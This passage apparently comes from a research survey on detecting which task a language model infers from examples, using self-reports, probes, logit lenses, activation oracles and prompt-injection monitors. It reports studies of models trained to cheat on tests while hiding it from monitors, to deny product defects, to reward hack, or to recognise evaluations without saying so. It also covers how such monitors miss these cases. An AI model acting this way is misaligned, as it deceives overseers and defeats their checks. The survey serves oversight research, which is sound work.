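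Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for an introspective report:

- It is accurate.
- It is grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report.
- The state influences the report internally, and not through earlier output that the model can read.
- The model represents the fact that it is in this state before it reports it.

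The last condition excludes reports that come only from a tendency to say a particular word. If researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and it says that it is thinking about love, that tendency alone could have produced the final word.

For an overseer, grounding matters most, and Hendel's experiment with conflicting tasks suggests a way to test it. Researchers would give the model a prompt showing letters followed by their successors, insert the vector for capitalising, and ask the model what it is about to do before it answers. A grounded report would be "capitalise the letter", while a guess based on the prompt would be "give the next letter". The question changes the prompt, so the researchers would also have to confirm that the vector still controls the answer.

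Lindsey ran a similar experiment with single concepts in Anthropic's Claude models. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought, and on some trials Lindsey added a vector for a concept, such as text in capitals, to the model's activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. They detected the injection at the start of the reply, before the vector had influenced any text from which they could have inferred it.

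In another experiment, the researchers placed the word "bread" in Claude's reply where it made no sense. When they asked about the word, Claude called it an accident. But when they added a "bread" vector to the activations that came before the word, Claude accepted it as intentional. The model's account of its own output depended on its earlier activations. Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail at such tasks and may invent much of the detail in their reports.

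### The reality check

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the evidence so far doesn't establish introspection. For a report to count as introspective, they require *privileged access*, meaning the report uses information nobody could recover from the input alone. They also require *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations rather than merely reacting to them.

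One line of evidence, from Ji-An and colleagues, fails the first requirement. In that experiment, researchers divided sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, showed the model some labelled sentences, and asked it to label more. Success was supposed to show that the model could monitor its activations. But Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the sentences' input vectors, taken before the first layer had processed them, and these classifiers did at least as well as the model. In a second version of the experiment, a probe determined the labels. When Singh's group retrained the probe on shuffled data so that it tracked nothing meaningful, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. The model had probably found an ordinary pattern in the sentences, as it does when it labels film reviews.

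A test of whether models know how strongly they hold a belief had the same flaw. The prompts contradicted known facts, for instance by naming Rome as the capital of France. Classifiers that received only two names from each prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", matched or beat the models.

Lindsey's experiment meets the first requirement, because the injected vector isn't in the prompt. Singh's group added a third kind of trial, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but didn't change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had roughly reproduced Claude's results, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. The models still couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of interference when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as another possible answer, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

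This second criticism is less decisive. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models that Lindsey tested, and detecting that something is unusual doesn't explain how Claude could name the concept. They do cite work by Lederman and Mahowald in which models detected an injection but couldn't identify it. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models can't introspect, and they note that a genuine monitor could represent a state without identifying its source.

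An overseer also does not need second-order computation, since a report that reliably tracks the inferred task is useful however the model produces it. Privileged access matters more, because without it the overseer could get the same information by showing the prompt to another model.

### The skill comes before the report

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) questioned a model without the examples in its context. They first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each character had randomly generated preferences over five attributes, such as price and noise, and the training data did not include statements of these preferences. The researchers then asked the model, in a fresh context, how much weight a character gives each attribute, which it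 could not work out from the prompt or common sense.

Skill is the correlation between the preferences implied by the model's choices and the intended ones, and faithfulness is the correlation between the implied preferences and the reported ones. At checkpoint 1,000, skill was 0.82 but faithfulness was 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, skill had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but didn't develop faithful reports.

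By the later checkpoint, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier. The researchers suspect that, for the model to report it, this information must be available early enough for existing mechanisms to put it into words. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, its reports became markedly more faithful, which supports this idea.

The researchers also compared the trained components that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. In 32 pairs of models, the similarity between the two sets averaged 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. A developer could in principle use this similarity to judge whether a report is grounded without reading it. But the preferences came from fine-tuning, so the same may not hold for a task inferred from a prompt.

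### Training models to report

Stating rules is itself a trainable skill. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on rules that require at least some number of conditions to hold:

| Training | Labels new items correctly | States the whole rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and labelling | 98% | 97% |

Both trained models also stated 94–98% of the rules correctly when they had to combine conditions in ways not in the training data. But the rules were all of a single artificial kind, and training required the correct rule for every example.

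A more general approach is to train the reasoning text to be informative about the answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, sample $n$ pieces of reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$, each with its output $o$, and reward piece $i$ by

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the other samples of reasoning. Training concentrates on the least informative 75% of the reasoning. A penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning discourages the model from developing a private code.

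In the review example, this reward favours revealing the rule only on queries where the two rules disagree. Suppose that 70% of the sampled reasoning adopts the praise rule and 30% the film rule, and that the model then gives the matching label 95% of the time. For the ramen review, where the rules disagree, the average probability of 1 is 0.68, so praise-rule reasoning that leads to 1 receives a reward of log(0.95/0.68), or about 0.33. For a positive film review, both rules give 1 with probability 0.95, so the reward is log(0.95/0.95), which is zero. Even when the rules disagree, reasoning that only stated "the label is 1" could receive as much reward as reasoning that explained why.

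Anwar's group mainly tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. One was a Qwen2.5-7B model trained to cheat on programming tests while hiding this from a monitor. After the new training, the model cheated on 26.6% of attempts, down from 86.3%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. For another model, which had learned to deny product defects to customers, the monitor's detection rate rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The method also helped with models that had no induced fault. On HarmBench, a monitor based on GPT-4.1-nano used the reasoning to predict whether a response would be safe, and its balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. It is not yet known whether these gains extend to stronger agents with faults that were not induced deliberately.

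*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, called the observer. The observer shares the assistant's weights but is rewarded only for accuracy. Its exercises include predicting how the assistant will respond to a prompt and explaining a response shaped by a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. The researchers used Qwen3.6-27B and tested the observer on five kinds of problem, including reward hacking and giving in to a user's opinion. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a random case with the problem above a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance.

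| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

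The researchers interpret the last row as evidence of privileged access. But those two models also did much worse than the outside model that read the transcript, so they may just have responded badly to the training. The gap between 0.907 and 0.828 is probably a fairer measure of what the observer adds. Training the observer also made the assistant itself more forthcoming, raising the score for asking it directly from 0.776 to 0.892.

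The study covers one model and only yes-or-no judgements, and the reward hacking test has just 40 cases. None of the five tests involves identifying which rule the model inferred from a set of examples. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

### What a correct report proves

A correct report shows that the model can produce the right description of the task. The description can be useful even if the model is only guessing from the prompt, because it may suggest a rule the overseer hadn't considered, such as the film rule.

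A model's description of a rule doesn't show that the rule produced its answers. After being trained only to state rules, Liu's model gave the right rule 96% of the time but still labelled items at chance. A report can also be true but incomplete. "1 means praise" fairly describes a model that mostly follows the praise rule, but it leaves out any weight the model still gives to the film rule.

An overseer can test a model's report of its task by choosing queries for which rival rules give different answers, then checking whether the model's answers match the rule it stated. If the system samples its answers, the overseer can run each query several times. A match supports the report for similar inputs, whether or not the model introspected. It gives less assurance about unusual inputs, or about a longer prompt whose later examples may change the task.

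A wrong or vague report of the task is weak evidence that a model is being deceptive, and equally weak evidence that it has not inferred a task. GPT-3 applied rules that it couldn't state, with no sign that it was concealing them.

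## Reading the inferred task from activations

A model that can't state its rule still has to use it, so an overseer with access to the activations can look for the rule there. If the overseer has a list of possible tasks, it only has to classify the activation by choosing the best match. Without a list, it has to name the task itself, and the candidates include every rule that anyone could write down. Classification works much better, but nobody may have thought to list the task that causes trouble.

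### Choosing from a list

Task vectors form a cluster for each task, and Hendel and colleagues found that the clusters of similar tasks lie near one another. Given clusters like these, a very simple classifier will do. It averages the labelled activations for each task $t$ to get a centre $\bar{h}_t$, then assigns a new activation $h$ to the task with the nearest centre:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\min_t \lVert h - \bar{h}_t \rVert$$

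This needs labelled prompts for every task, and the prompts should resemble the ones the overseer will monitor. Chen's group found that a request's activation drifts as harmful examples accumulate before it, so centres computed from short prompts may mislabel the same request in a long one. The classifier also always returns something from its list, unless the overseer sets a distance beyond which it answers "none of these". (Probes for task drift avoid the list by looking only for a change of task.)

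Hendel's tasks often had different kinds of input, such as letters and French words, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the input. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) made this harder by using two families of six tasks, within which the inputs looked alike and only the rule differed. One family asked for the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence, and the other applied different logical operations to pairs of binary numbers. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the better the activations identified the task, the better the model tended to perform it. An unclear reading may therefore mean that the model itself has not clearly inferred the task.

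Some tasks may not be separate in a model's activations, in which case a classifier can't tell them apart, even if the difference is obvious to an overseer. Han and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems in which only 4 of 16 input numbers mattered, and the hidden task was which four. Tasks whose sets of four didn't overlap ended up in separate clusters, but tasks with overlapping sets were still partly merged at the end of training. Another model learned three kinds of regression well, yet its activations for them overlapped heavily, apparently because it used the same algorithm for all three.

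### The logit lens

The simplest way to name a task borrows the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens takes the step that normally turns the final vector into token scores and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer $l$:

$$\text{scores} = W_U \,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h^l)$$

LayerNorm rescales the activation, and the matrix $W_U$ turns it into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens show roughly what the model would predict next if it skipped the remaining layers. The method needs no training or list of tasks.

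Hendel and colleagues decoded task vectors from LLaMA 13B into tokens. For naming capitals, the top ten tokens included "capital", "cities" and "administrative", along with "Paris" and "Madrid". For translating French into English, they included "English" and "equivalent". The words describing the task did not appear in the prompt, which is good evidence that the vectors encode the task's meaning.

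This is weaker evidence that an overseer could work out an unknown task from such a list, because the researchers already knew each task and could underline the tokens that fitted. The French list also contained "Mason", "immer" and "Santi". For one grammar task, the only relevant token was "partici", presumably the start of "participle", in a list with "Lorenzo" and "Isabel".

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to name the task. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports that some of the features they find in a task vector clearly match its task. Someone still has to interpret each feature from the texts that activate it.

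### Vectors that steer but can't be read

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested the lens on 12 tasks in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each task, Nadaf subtracted the average activation without examples from the average with examples, and added the difference to new prompts that had no examples. Separately, the lens looked for the correct answer in the model's activations on such prompts, with nothing added. The expectation was that some vectors would fail to steer even though the lens could find the answer. The opposite was more common:

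| | Lens finds the answer | Lens doesn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering works | 58 | 10 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 1 |

The thresholds for success were low. Steering counted as working if accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens counted as finding the answer if the right token was among its top ten on more than 10% of inputs at some layer. Even so, some gaps between the two methods were very large. For naming capitals in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

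The steering vectors were no easier to read. Vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy projected to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode an instruction to compute something rather than the result, and warns that monitors based on the lens could miss them.

This doesn't show that task classifiers fail, because the study looked for the answer, not the task's identity. A vector can mean "name the capital" without containing "Paris". The study's readability measure also counted only correct answers among a vector's top 50 tokens, so it would not have counted "capital". The subtraction may also have removed the task's name. Every prompt template named the task, as in "What is the capital of {X}?", with or without examples, so whatever that wording contributed to both averages would cancel out. The classifier from Li's group did look for the task's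 identity, and found it at nearly every position.

Nadaf also tried to recover the ten unreadable answers with a nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network trained on the activations, and recovered five. To check that the probe wasn't just learning which answers are common, Nadaf trained a second one on shuffled labels. This check mattered most for the colours of objects, where the real probe had the right colour in its top ten 82–88% of the time, but the shuffled-label probe did at least as well. No method in the study recovered the other five answers, though a larger probe might.

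Whether the lens can detect steering depends on the model. In Mistral's instruction-tuned model, adding the vector for object colours raised the lens's success rate from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama and Gemma, successful steering barely changed the lens's readings on tasks that the lens couldn't read before. An overseer would therefore have to validate the lens separately for each model.

### Activation oracles

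An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in words about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to read. To read three activations from layer 18, for example, an overseer gives the oracle the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

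$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The fraction keeps only the direction of $v_i$, and the factor in front scales the result to the length of $h_i$. The oracle never receives the other model's input text.

The training data had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone it set for the assistant. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the remaining 600,000 or so, the task was to predict the words just before or after the activations. These need no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

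Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to hide something, a setting very different from the oracles' training data. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, the oracle was given activations from a prompt containing only a fictional person's name and had to state facts the model had learned about that person. It was correct about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5.

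In the test closest to an inferred task, a model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. None of these tests used a task implied by worked examples, so they don't show how often an oracle could identify such a task.

### Invented answers and recovered text

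Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles often guess and give no sign of doubt. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found this to be a serious problem in practice. They mostly used the released oracle for Qwen3 32B to read the model's activations while it reasoned through ordinary problems. Of the oracle's answers, 49.4% were too vague to check, such as a report that the model was uncertain about its calculations. More specific answers could be badly wrong. While the model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

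An oracle's correct answers can also mislead. More than half of its training teaches it to reconstruct nearby words, so it may recover the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. Jakkli and colleagues call this *text inversion*. An overseer using an oracle that does this learns nothing they couldn't learn by reading the prompt.

They tested for it by giving the model either a complete puzzle or one with a necessary fact missing. They took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from its reasoning about the complete puzzle and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete one. The oracle then read activations for the same words in both contexts. In 53 of 54 cases it gave the same verdict on whether information was missing, and it never identified what was missing. The researchers didn't check whether a probe could tell these activations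 apart, so the activations may not have contained the information.

A different test, which did include a probe, used cases where the model changed its answer to match a user's preference but didn't mention the preference in its reasoning. The oracle distinguished these cases from normal ones with an AUC of at most 0.60 (the ranking score used for the observer in the last section, where 0.5 is chance). A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers evaluated it on its own training data, which probably inflated the score.

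An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle did as well or better without activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of the study, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training to address these problems. A language model split the target model's reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. The researchers also supplied the oracle with activations from five neighbouring layers, trained it on text the target model had written, and doubled the strength of the injected activations.

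Together, these changes raised the score on their new benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The oracle's score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and its score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

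They also argue that Jakkli's test of agreement with users underestimated the oracles, which tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a similar task, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, but the probabilities behind them gave an AUC of 0.83. This bias can't fully explain Jakkli's results, which were already AUCs. The two groups may have used different data or calculated the AUC differently.

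### Choosing is easier than naming

An overseer could tolerate wrong answers if the oracle indicated which ones to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways of estimating how reliable an answer is, using the secret-word task with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples per oracle. In the free-text format, the oracle had to produce the word itself. For forced choice, the researchers computed the probability the oracle assigned to each of the 20 words and took the highest.

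| Oracle | Right in free text | Right in forced choice | AUC of forced-choice confidence | AUC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.940 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.936 | 0.404 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.922 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.959 | 0.531 |

Here the AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless, and the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Forced choice gave better answers and a good measure of confidence.

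In most of its wrong free-text answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words. It wrote "secret", "password" or nothing, because generic words took probability away from the right one. Even when 20 sampled answers all missed the word, forced choice picked it about a quarter of the time. An oracle that fails to name a task may therefore still pick out its description from a list. This helps an overseer who has a good list of candidates, but forced choice will pick one of them even if the true task is missing.

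Without a list, an overseer can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Bauer and colleagues took ten samples per question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions passed. By my calculation, the filter discarded about 60% of the answers that would have been correct. That may be acceptable in an audit, where someone can investigate the confident answers first, but a monitor that must judge every prompt would get no answer most of the time.

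### Blind spots from training

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the exact model it will read can make it less accurate. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained oracles on the activations of different copies. When the hiding models had trained only on the word game and still gave hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word.

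The blind spot was specific to the concept. When an oracle trained on the "leaf" model was given a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", it gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. A probe could still find "leaf" inside the oracle, so the oracle encoded the word but didn't report it. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to report the word.

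One likely cause is that the training activations all contained a trace of "leaf" that was irrelevant to the training answers, so the oracle learned to ignore it. If so, tasks inferred from a prompt should be less affected, because they vary between prompts, but an oracle could easily learn to ignore a model's constant habits. If the developer has an earlier version of the model without the habit, training the oracle on that version would help.

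### Unspoken awareness of being evaluated

A model's belief about whether it is being tested is like an inferred task, because the model forms it from the prompt and may not mention it. The model's own reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to that belief. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned them spontaneously only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

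To test whether activations do better, Donnelly and colleagues needed to know when a model had recognised a test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its final answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention this in its reasoning. On harmful requests from HarmBench, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers normally, 94.3% when the system prompt described an evaluation, and none when the system prompt denied that there was one.

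The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model began to reason. They built every tool on the original model, so none could have learned what the symbol meant. They used probes, an activation oracle, and the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that approximates the remaining layers by their average effect instead of skipping them.

| Tool, best version | Median AUC over four datasets |
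|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |

None of these methods is reliable enough to act on. The lens reached 0.821 on real user conversations but only 0.516 on a set of prompts written to trigger suspicion. The table's scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes, 22 lens readings and 18 oracle readings after seeing the results. The symbol is an imperfect label, since it mostly tracked whether a prompt looked like a test question rather than suspicion about why someone was asking.

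### The four reviews

Suppose a model has read the four film and restaurant reviews, followed by "A moving film, beautifully acted", and is about to answer 1, as both rules require. As before, it gives the praise rule a weight of 0.7 and the film rule 0.3. Judging by the results above, an overseer who reads the activation at the final arrow might get something like this:

| Tool | Invented but plausible output | Main difficulty |
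|---|---|---|
| Classifier with both rules on its list | Praise 0.7, film 0.3 | Someone had to think of the film rule and make labelled prompts for it |
| Classifier with only the praise rule and unrelated tasks | Praise 0.99 | The film rule isn't available |
| Logit lens | "1", "positive", "movie" and several fragments | "1" fits both rules, and the words may describe the query |
| Oracle, free text | "The assistant is rating reviews" | Anyone who read the prompt could say this |
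| Oracle, choosing between the two rules | Praise 0.8, film 0.2 | It must choose even if both are wrong |

A correct reading has to predict what the model does when the rules disagree. In the earlier calculation, these weights gave a probability of 0.68 for answering 1 to "The ramen was superb". A reading of 0.99 for the praise rule would give 0.94, which is clearly too high, even though the classifier chose the more likely rule. "Rating reviews" also fails because it doesn't specify which label the ramen should get.

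A correct reading on one prompt could be a lucky guess from the text. To test for this, researchers could reorder the four reviews, which may change how much weight the model gives each rule. For each order, they would take the reading on the film query, where both rules give the answer 1, so that the tool can't succeed by detecting the coming answer. They would then replace the film query with the ramen one and record the model's probability of answering 1. A tool that reads the model's state should predict how this probability changes with the order. As a baseline, another language model would make the same prediction from the text of the prompts. If the order made no difference, researchers would need another way to vary the rule, such as comparing models that treat the reviews differently.

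Accurate predictions still wouldn't prove that the model uses the information the tool reads, since Li's group could identify tasks at positions where the activations had little effect on the answer. Researchers could check this by patching the activations. If the tool has found the film rule, moving the activation further towards that rule should make the model more likely to label the ramen 0.

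## Monitoring the inferred task instead of the written instruction

An overseer who can estimate the inferred task, even roughly, still has to decide whether it is the right one. One proposal is to compare it with the task that the model has permission to do. That takes four steps:

1. *Fix the authorised task.* Before the model reads any examples or outside text, someone with the authority to do so states what it may do. The statement has to be precise enough to rule things out. "Help the customer" rules out very little, and users often leave part of the task to their examples.
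2. *Estimate the inferred task.* The overseer can question the model, read its activations with a probe or an activation oracle, or see how it answers chosen queries. Any of these can miss a task that nobody thought of.
3. *Compare the two.* They need a common form, such as a description in words or a set of predicted answers. Raw vectors are a poor choice, because one task can produce different vectors in different formats and a model may be dividing its probability among several tasks.
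4. *Act.* The system can block the answer, ask the user or send the case to a reviewer. It needs a threshold for doing so, and a badly chosen one either swamps the reviewers or lets the bad cases through.

Overseers could use Bigelow's crossover point $N^*$ to help decide how many examples should trigger a check, but only where someone has measured it for that model and behaviour.

Nobody appears to have built all four steps for tasks implied by examples. The closest work is on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text, such as a web page or an email, that a model will process for someone else.

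### Detecting task drift

In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) built TaskTracker to detect task drift, in which a model switches from its user's task to another one in its input.

TaskTracker takes two readings. For the first, the model processes only the user's task, $u$. For the second, it processes the same task followed by the outside text, $d$. Both prompts end by asking the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, but the model never writes the list, because the detector needs only the activation at the last token. If $h_l$ is that activation at layer $l$, the detector computes

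$$\Delta_l = h_l(u, d) - h_l(u)$$

and a linear probe classifies the difference as clean or drifted. The first reading stands in for the authorised task and the second for the inferred one, so the system can compare them without putting either into words.

The training data paired Wikipedia paragraphs with questions about them or with general tasks such as summarising. In the poisoned versions, the paragraph also contained an unrelated instruction or trivia question. Abdelnabi and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks and malicious requests out of the training data, then tested the probes on both and on programming tasks. At the best layer, the probes scored an AUC of at least 0.99 on all six models, which had between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, probes trained on a twentieth of the data did nearly as well.

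The score fell to 0.934 on a harder, private collection of about 13,000 cases, which included very long documents, several languages, computer code and subtly worded injections. Retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989, which suggests that the original probe had learned something narrower than "the task has changed". Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found the same weakness in other probes for malicious prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. Across four models, the gap was 8 to 16.5 points. Fomin also says that TaskTracker trains and tests within the same datasets. This criticism seems a little harsh, since many of TaskTracker's test paragraphs and most of its injected tasks came from collections that it had not trained on.

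It is also unclear whether TaskTracker detects the task the model has taken on or just the presence of an instruction. A second version of the detector measures the distance between the two readings. In Mixtral 8x7B, this distance averaged 0.55 for clean text, 1.57 for attacks, and 1.15 for ordinary chat logs, which are full of requests. When a firmly worded prompt told the model to ignore any instructions in the logs, their average fell to 0.54, so the detector was apparently responding to how the model would treat the text. But the distances were about the same whether the models carried out an injection or ignored it.

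TaskTracker's targets are all explicit instructions. A few searches turned up no published test of TaskTracker or any other monitor on tasks implied only by demonstrations. Liu and colleagues come closest. They measured which parts of a rule models recover from examples, but did not build a monitor.

TaskTracker would also need a different design for such tasks. When users supply the examples, the examples are part of $u$, so both readings include their effect and the subtraction removes it. The overseer could take the first reading after the instruction alone and the second after the examples, but nearly every few-shot prompt would then show a difference, because examples are supposed to change what the model does. The probe would have to distinguish examples that replace the instructed task from examples that only add detail to it. Training it would require prompts of both kinds, with the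 model's answers used to determine which rule it actually followed. The position of the reading also matters, because Li and colleagues found that representations able to make a model perform the task form only at certain tokens.

### Noticing an instruction and following it

A model acts on the task it infers, so a monitor has to detect which instructions the model follows, not just which ones it notices. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared how well five ways of reading a model's internal state make this distinction. They gave 2,000 prompts containing injected instructions to each of two models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, and had a language model judge whether each response followed the injection. They then measured how well each method distinguished the followed attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts, and the ignored attacks from the same 1,000. Each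 cell gives the AUC for Qwen, then for Gemma.

| Method | What it measures | Followed attacks | Ignored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | How far attention moves away from the trusted instruction | 0.949, 0.887 | 0.691, 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the model has encountered an injection | 0.873, 0.855 | 0.812, 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | Whether outside text looks like a system message to the model | 0.822, 0.802 | 0.631, 0.757 |
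| Jacobian lens | Concepts that the model could put into words | 0.753, 0.519 | 0.850, 0.788 |
| PIShield | Whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.637, 0.821 | 0.898, 0.980 |

PIShield was the best method on Gemma overall, but on both models it detected failed attacks better than successful ones. This may be because a model that recognises an attack both resists it and shows clearer signs of it. Attention Tracker did best on successful attacks, presumably because a model must draw on the injected text to follow it.

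Part of the difference may come from wording. The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with rewritten ones that succeeded, and on Gemma these made up 234 of the 569 successes. They also adapted the five methods to a common prompt format, so the scores can't be used to rank the original systems. Still, the gap between the first three methods and the last two appeared on both models.

A model may also recognise an injection and still not resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an earlier study of Qwen3-8B in which a probe correctly flagged 634 turns containing an injection. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

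Attention Tracker would probably not work unchanged on prompts with demonstrations. It treats a shift of attention away from the instruction as a warning sign, but a model has to attend to a user's examples to learn from them.

### Rerunning the prompt

An overseer without access to activations can change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to protect agents. When an agent proposes a tool call, such as sending an email, AttriGuard runs the agent again with the same history but rewrites the outside text to sound less like a command. For instance, it turns a direct order to send a report into a third-person description of that order. If the agent no longer proposes an equivalent call, the command in the text probably caused the original call, so AttriGuard blocks it.

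Ideally, the test would measure how much the outside text raises the probability of the call $c$:

$$\log p(c \mid \text{original text}) - \log p(c \mid \text{weakened text})$$

Many APIs don't return these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the model still makes the call. With this protection, none of four standard kinds of attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. When attackers knew how the defence worked and could keep adjusting their text, they succeeded in 6.6% of 61 cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama. In the same test, between 25% and 82% of attacks succeeded against the strongest rival defences.

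Protection roughly tripled the running time, from 14 to 41 seconds per task on Llama, and doubled the number of tokens. It also produced false alarms. On long travel-booking tasks, Llama completed about 20% fewer tasks with no attacker present, because its choices varied from run to run and legitimate calls sometimes failed to reappear. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures, has a good remedy for this kind of noise. It pairs each altered rerun with a placebo, which replays the agent's original action unchanged and then lets the agent continue with fresh samples. The method counts only a difference between the two reruns as an effect of the change.

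AttriGuard rewrites commands to soften them, but "Apple → Red" contains no command. Turning the pair into a report, such as "the text lists apple beside red", might still weaken its effect. In the Gemini experiments described earlier, bad advice lost nearly all its effect when it appeared in documents instead of the assistant's own answers. With demonstrations, though, an overseer can intervene more directly by removing the examples, changing their labels, or changing only the query.

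### Testing the four reviews

Suppose the film and restaurant reviews appear under the instruction "Write 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one", and the user's query is "A moving film, beautifully acted". The authorised task is the praise rule. Removing the examples is no help here, because the model answers 1 with or without them. The other two changes are more informative:

| Prompt | Model follows the instruction | Model takes the praise rule from the examples | Model takes the film rule from the examples |
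|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels of all four examples swapped | 1 | 0 | 0 |
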